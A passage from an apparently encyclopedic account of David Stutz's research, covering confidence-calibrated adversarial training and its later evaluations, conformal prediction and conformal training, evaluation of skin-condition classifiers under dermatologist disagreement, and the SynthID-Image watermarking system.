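| L2 (overall size of the change) | 99.4% / 29.0% | 98.4% / 52.2% / 70.9% |
| L1 (sum of all changes) | 99.5% / 31.7% | 98.4% / 58.8% / 96.9% |
| L0 (number of changed pixels) | 73.6% / 3.5% | 74.4% / 23.0% / 36.9% |

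CCAT also had a lower error than standard adversarial training on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, at 10.1% against 16.6% before any rejection. It rejected every image that the team had built from random noise to produce high-confidence predictions, while the standard network accepted 75% of them on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, however, CCAT did worse than both rival methods against the attack used in training, and it failed almost completely when that attack was twice as large. A real attacker can choose whichever attack works best. When Stutz counted the worst result across all the attacks not used in training, CCAT's error on CIFAR-10 was 94.8%, against 99.2% for the standard method. The gap was much larger on SVHN, at 61.1% against 99.9%.

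### Did the defence hold up?

Methods that detect and reject adversarial examples have a poor record. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten such methods and found that adversarial examples were much harder to detect than researchers had thought. Many detectors had been tested only against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Stutz and his supervisors knew this history, so they designed attacks specifically against CCAT.

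In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that anyone with a detector that works for changes up to ε can build a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2. If the detector accepts an input, the classifier copies its label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within ε/2 for an input that the detector accepts and uses that input's label.

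The search always succeeds when the detector is robust, because the original image is within ε/2 of the perturbed one and the detector accepts it. Any other image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the detector never accepts a wrong label. The search would take far too long in practice, but there is little evidence that computing time limits robust classifiers.

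A very strong result for a detector therefore implies that a very strong classifier is possible. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. For one detector, the claimed accuracy of 75% under attack implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against attacks half as large. The best known classifier reached 30% against attacks of that smaller size.

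CCAT was not among the 14, and the same check does not flag its CIFAR-10 result as implausible. An error of 68.4% at ε = 0.03 implies that a classifier could reach about 32% accuracy at ε = 0.015, and the best classifiers had already reached about 79% at nearly the same perturbation size. But the check can only detect implausibly strong results, so a modest one like this could still be wrong.

CCAT was probably less robust than Stutz first reported. In the thesis, he discusses two later evaluations of it on CIFAR-10. The first used Adaptive AutoAttack, which automatically searches for suitable attacks. When he reran it at ε = 0.03, it produced an error of 65.6%, slightly below his own figure. The second, from 2022, used an improved version of his attack and two others, with 100 restarts of 1,000 steps each, and raised the error to 92.5%.

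Stutz acknowledged that this suggests "very poor robustness", but noted that the attack took up to 2,077 minutes, or about 35 hours. He argued that making attacks this slow can be enough in many practical applications. That is a reasonable defence against someone who has to fool a system thousands of times, but much weaker against someone who needs only one altered image and can prepare it in advance.

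In the original paper's tests on SVHN, the best single attack against CCAT reached an error of 23.6%, while all 84 attempts together reached 39.1%. For standard adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. The team took CCAT's larger gap as evidence that it is harder to break, but the gap also meant that more attempts kept finding new failures, so the true error was likely higher than reported. CCAT's gains against unfamiliar attacks may shrink in the same way under an equally thorough search.

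Tramèr considered adversarial training the only defence tested by experiment, rather than by proof, that had held up over time. But in 2022, the best CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without extra data still got about a fifth of images wrong when attackers could change each pixel by up to 4/255, or 1.6% of its range.

### Awards

The chip maker Qualcomm supported the work on both CCAT and bit errors through its Innovation Fellowship Europe 2019. That year, Stutz presented the manifold paper at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where young researchers meet winners of major prizes in mathematics and computer science. A 2021 workshop on adversarial machine learning in computer vision named the bit-error work a distinguished paper.

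In 2023, the German Association for Pattern Recognition (DAGM) gave the thesis its MVTec Dissertation Award, a 2,500-euro prize for an outstanding dissertation from the previous year. The 2024 award went to Francesco Croce, also for a thesis on adversarial robustness. Croce and Hein had developed AutoAttack, the set of attacks Stutz used to measure robustness in the paper on flat minima.

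## How did he come to Google DeepMind, and what does he work on there?

Stutz first worked at DeepMind as an intern while he was a doctoral student in Saarbrücken. In his thesis acknowledgements, he credits someone he knew from his studies with bringing him there. Taylan Cemgil hosted the internship and supervised it with Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Arnaud Doucet. Stutz remembers long discussions with Dvijotham about which ideas to drop. The four wrote a paper that came out in October 2021 and lists Stutz under both DeepMind and the Max Planck Institute, so the internship had begun by then.

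When he finished his thesis in March 2022, he had a full-time job at DeepMind to return to. He thanks Pushmeet Kohli, later a co-author, for "the opportunity to come back full-time", and says the endorsement from his three supervisors, especially Cemgil, made the coming years there possible. He also thanks colleagues for helping him apply his work to health, which became one of his main subjects at DeepMind.

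Stutz's title is research scientist, according to his GitHub profile and the announcement of *Conformal Prediction under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, an online seminar he gave for a Heidelberg data science series. In October 2025, *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), a paper on watermarks, still listed him at Google DeepMind, the laboratory's name since 2023.

### Conformal prediction

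In the abstract of his thesis, Stutz calls accuracy on a fixed test set "clearly insufficient for safe deployment" and adds that even robust models come with no guarantee. Conformal prediction provides one kind of guarantee by using a trained classifier to produce a set of possible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. *Conformal prediction for reliable AI* (Paoletti, 2025) gives the example of a program that sorts MRI images into "normal" and "cancer". A doctor using it needs to know which outcomes are unlikely enough to rule out, which a single label doesn't show.

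Suppose someone wants sets that contain the true label 90% of the time, and has 19 labelled images that the classifier was not trained on. For each image, the program computes an error score, 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. It sorts the 19 scores and takes the 18th smallest as its threshold. For a new image, it includes every label whose error score is no higher than the threshold.

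If the threshold is 0.70, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. For a picture to which the classifier assigns probabilities of 48% for cat, 35% for dog and 17% for truck, the set is {cat, dog}.

The 18th score is the right one because the new image's true label also has an error score, which makes 20 in total. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. The set misses the true label only if the score ranks 19th or 20th, which happens 2 times in 20. With $n$ calibration images and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, and the guarantee is

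$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $C(X)$ is the set for image $X$ and $Y$ is the true label. The classifier doesn't have to be good for this to hold. A bad one just produces large sets, so researchers compare methods by average set size.

One limit of the guarantee is that coverage (the share of cases in which the set contains the true label) is an average over all images. A program with 90% coverage overall might cover nearly every car but far fewer cats. ML Anthology's list of his publications, *Stutz, David*, includes a 2026 journal paper, written with nine co-authors, on conformal prediction for infrequent classes, where an average guarantee helps least.

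Second, the calibration images and the new image must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This fails if the new images are of a different kind. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) calibrated a classifier for 90% coverage on ordinary photographs and then tested it on automatically altered versions. Coverage fell to slightly above 80%. Adding altered photographs to the calibration data raised coverage significantly but made the sets larger.

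### Conformal training

Conformal prediction normally starts only after training. Training rewards the network for giving the correct label a high probability but doesn't encourage small prediction sets. In the paper from the internship, *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers* (2021), Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues moved conformal prediction into training. They presented the paper at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, in 2022.

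The general idea was not new. Colombo and Vovk (2020), in *Training conformal predictors*, had already trained a classifier of handwritten digits on a measure of how well conformal prediction worked. Their model had only one adjustable number, so they could simply try many values. A neural network has far too many weights for that. Its training needs to know how a tiny change in each weight affects the loss, but a tiny change usually leaves every label either in or out of the set, as it was before. Stutz and his co-authors therefore replaced the hard steps with smooth ones:

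1. Split each batch of training images in half.
2. Compute a threshold $\tau$ on the first half, using an approximate form of sorting that responds smoothly to small changes.
3. On the second half, give each label $k$ a degree of membership between 0 and 1 instead of including or excluding it.
4. Penalise large sets and update the weights.
5. After training, discard these thresholds and run ordinary conformal prediction on separate calibration images.

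The degree of membership and the penalty are

$$C_k(x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{p_k(x)-\tau}{T}\right), \qquad \Omega(x) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k C_k(x) - 1\Big)$$

Here $p_k(x)$ is the probability of label $k$, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. $T$ controls how gradually it rises. For the picture above, with $\tau = 0.30$ and $T = 0.1$, the memberships are 0.86 for cat, 0.62 for dog and 0.21 for truck. They add up to 1.69, and subtracting 1, so that a set with a single label gets no penalty, gives a penalty of 0.69. In their experiments, the team used logarithms of the probabilities because training on the plain probabilities was difficult.

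The smooth steps only approximate conformal prediction, so they guarantee nothing by themselves. The last step restores the guarantee because it applies the standard procedure to the finished network.

Calibrating on every batch also prevents the network from making the sets look small by lowering all its probabilities, because the threshold would fall with them. To shrink the sets, the network has to separate the true label from the others. A method that Bellotti developed around the same time kept the threshold fixed during training, and in the team's tests it produced larger sets than ordinary training on three of five datasets.

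The table compares average set sizes at 99% coverage. THR is the threshold rule described above. APS adds up the label probabilities, starting with the most likely label, which tends to spread coverage more evenly over easy and hard images.

| Dataset | THR: ordinary / conformal training | APS: ordinary / conformal training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2.23 / 2.11 | 2.50 / 2.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 2.05 / 1.67 | 2.36 / 1.72 |
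| EMNIST (characters) | 2.66 / 2.49 | 4.23 / 2.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.93 / 2.84 | 3.30 / 2.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.63 / 10.44 | 16.62 / 12.73 |

Conformal training shrank the sets by 1.8% to 18.5% with THR and by 11.2% to 32.2% with APS. The gains with APS are larger partly because it had a weaker starting point. On CIFAR-100, someone using APS could shrink the sets more by switching to THR than by adopting conformal training. The gains with THR on the two CIFAR datasets are small, probably because the team retrained only a simple final layer on top of an existing network.

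Conformal training also has drawbacks. When the team trained networks from scratch, accuracy was sometimes 2% to 6% lower, even though the sets were smaller. Training also failed on MNIST with batches of 100 images, because half a batch, or 50 images, is too few to estimate a threshold for 99% coverage.

The method's greater strength may be that it can influence which labels appear together. The team had medical diagnosis in mind, where a set that mixes harmless conditions with a very dangerous one could cause needless anxiety and tests. They tried this on CIFAR-100 by penalising sets that contained natural things when the picture showed something human-made. The share of such sets fell from 40% to 16%. A serious drawback is that the average set grew to 16.5 labels, compared with about 10.4 in the main experiment. The guarantee also covers only the overall average, so a hospital that trained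 a network this way would have to check separately that the sets still include the dangerous condition when the patient has it.

In the paper's ethics statement, Stutz and colleagues say they expect conformal prediction to increase trust among doctors and patients. They also note that they used only standard benchmarks and no medical data.

### When doctors disagree about the answer

Stutz's medical work raised a new problem because calibration and measuring accuracy both require correct labels, but doctors often disagree on them. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, using photographs of skin conditions. Stutz is one of five equal first authors. The dataset covers 419 conditions, and several dermatologists labelled each case by listing the conditions they thought possible, in order of likelihood.

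In one case, five of six dermatologists listed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and four listed hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels. The usual way to combine such lists gives a condition 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and splits the points between tied conditions. This rule gives hemangioma 33% of the points and melanoma 27%. Earlier evaluations kept only the condition with the most points, so hemangioma became the "correct" answer. A classifier whose top three conditions were hemangioma and two kinds of mole would have passed, even though it missed the possible cancer.

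More or better-trained dermatologists could settle some disagreements. Others remain because a photograph doesn't contain enough information, and a doctor would normally ask questions or order tests. Stutz and his co-authors therefore used a statistical model to draw 1,000 plausible versions of the combined opinion for each case, and scored the classifier against all of them instead of a single answer. In the melanoma case, this classifier's set included the top condition in only 70% of the draws under one statistical model and 52% under another. A second classifier, whose set included melanoma, scored 100% and 99%.

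In at least a quarter of the cases, the draws often disagreed about the most likely condition. A classifier's accuracy varied by up to 4% depending on the draw, which could easily change which of two similar classifiers looks better. When the team required the classifiers to match the two or three most likely conditions, scores fell sharply and the ranking of the four classifiers changed. Sorting the conditions into low, medium and high risk helped, but many cases remained uncertain.

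These figures depend on how much one trusts the dermatologists, which is a setting in the model. Nobody knows the right value, so the team tried a range. The method also can't reliably separate disagreements caused by careless labelling from those caused by hard cases.

The same disagreement weakens conformal prediction, because if the calibration labels are chosen by vote, the coverage guarantee applies only to labels chosen that way. In the paper on ambiguous labels, Stutz and colleagues used voted labels to calibrate a skin condition classifier for 73% coverage. They chose 73% because the classifier's three most likely conditions included the voted label in 72.6% of cases. When they counted every condition in proportion to the dermatologists' support for it, average coverage was only 62%.

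Their solution, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, draws several labels for each calibration case in proportion to that support. With ten draws, the case above would count as hemangioma about three times and as melanoma about three times. This brought average coverage to the 73% target, but the average set grew from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions.

The proven guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. With one draw per case, the full guarantee holds, but coverage varies a lot depending on which labels are drawn. With several draws, coverage varies less, but the copies of each case are no longer exchangeable with a new case. The allowed error rate in the proof then doubles, so the proven minimum for a 73% target is only 46%. A second version of the method gets close to the full guarantee by setting aside part of the calibration data for a correction.

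The dataset records dermatologists' opinions, so both versions offer a guarantee about what a group of dermatologists would say, not that the set contains the patient's actual disease. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that ordinary calibration implicitly makes the same kind of assumption. They also call for tests of how the method affects different demographic groups.

In *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024), Michele Caprio, Stutz, Shuo Li and Arnaud Doucet later moved from sets of labels to credal regions, which are sets of probability distributions over the labels. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), which cites Stutz, objects that studies of this kind show that uncertain labels cause problems but don't explain why, or whether the problems are universal. Its explanation is that experts can almost never score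 highly unless the labels are fairly certain. When the labels are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone labelling at random. If so, a low score on the hardest skin cases reveals little about the classifier or the doctors.

### Larger medical projects

Stutz has also contributed to larger projects, where his own share is harder to identify. One is Med-Gemini, a family of medical models that Google built from its Gemini models. His GitHub profile features the code and data from a project that relabelled MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, for Med-Gemini. This is close to his dermatology work, since a wrong or ambiguous answer key distorts a model's exam score in the same way.

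He is also a co-author of a study of conversational diagnostic AI, in which a program interviews a patient about symptoms. Google Research's page on Alan Karthikesalingam, a senior author of the dermatology evaluation, lists Stutz tenth among the study's many authors. The study's title doesn't name AMIE, Google's research system for such conversations, but it describes the work as a prospective feasibility study in primary care. Such a study follows new patients to see whether a system is workable in practice, and a larger trial would have to show whether patients benefit.

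### SynthID-Image

SynthID-Image involves the robustness questions he studied in his doctorate. It marks images made by Google's AI models with an invisible watermark that a detector can recognise. Google announced it in August 2023, and by October 2025 it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

One neural network, the encoder, adds a watermark by slightly changing a finished image, and another, the decoder, looks for it. Because the encoder works on the finished image, the same system can serve any image generator. A note about the image's origin can be attached to the file instead, but such notes often get lost by accident and are easy to delete. The watermark also carries a short code, the payload, with further information about where the image came from.

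These aims conflict because a stronger signal survives cropping and compression better and can hold more information, but people are more likely to see it. Gowal and colleagues relied mainly on human raters to judge visibility because automatic measures were unreliable. Speed also matters, particularly for the decoder, which may eventually have to check much of what people share online.

In the published tests, the team set each method to falsely flag 0.1% of unmarked images, which would still mean a million false alarms per billion images. At this setting, SynthID-O, a version available to Google's partners, had the least visible watermark and missed the fewest marked images after common alterations. This is a strong result, but the team chose the alterations itself, and other researchers disagree about which ones a test should include.

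Attackers may try to remove a watermark, forge one on a real photograph or copy the system. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible, so they aim to make the main attacks difficult and resource-intensive, for instance by limiting how often someone can query the detector. Stutz also defended confidence-calibrated adversarial training on the grounds that attacks on it require substantial resources, but the argument is more convincing for watermarking because Google can restrict access to the detector.

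The paper names Sven Gowal as the project's lead and Stutz as one of nine core contributors, who are listed in random order. Stutz therefore had a central role in the project, but the list doesn't show which parts of the system he built.
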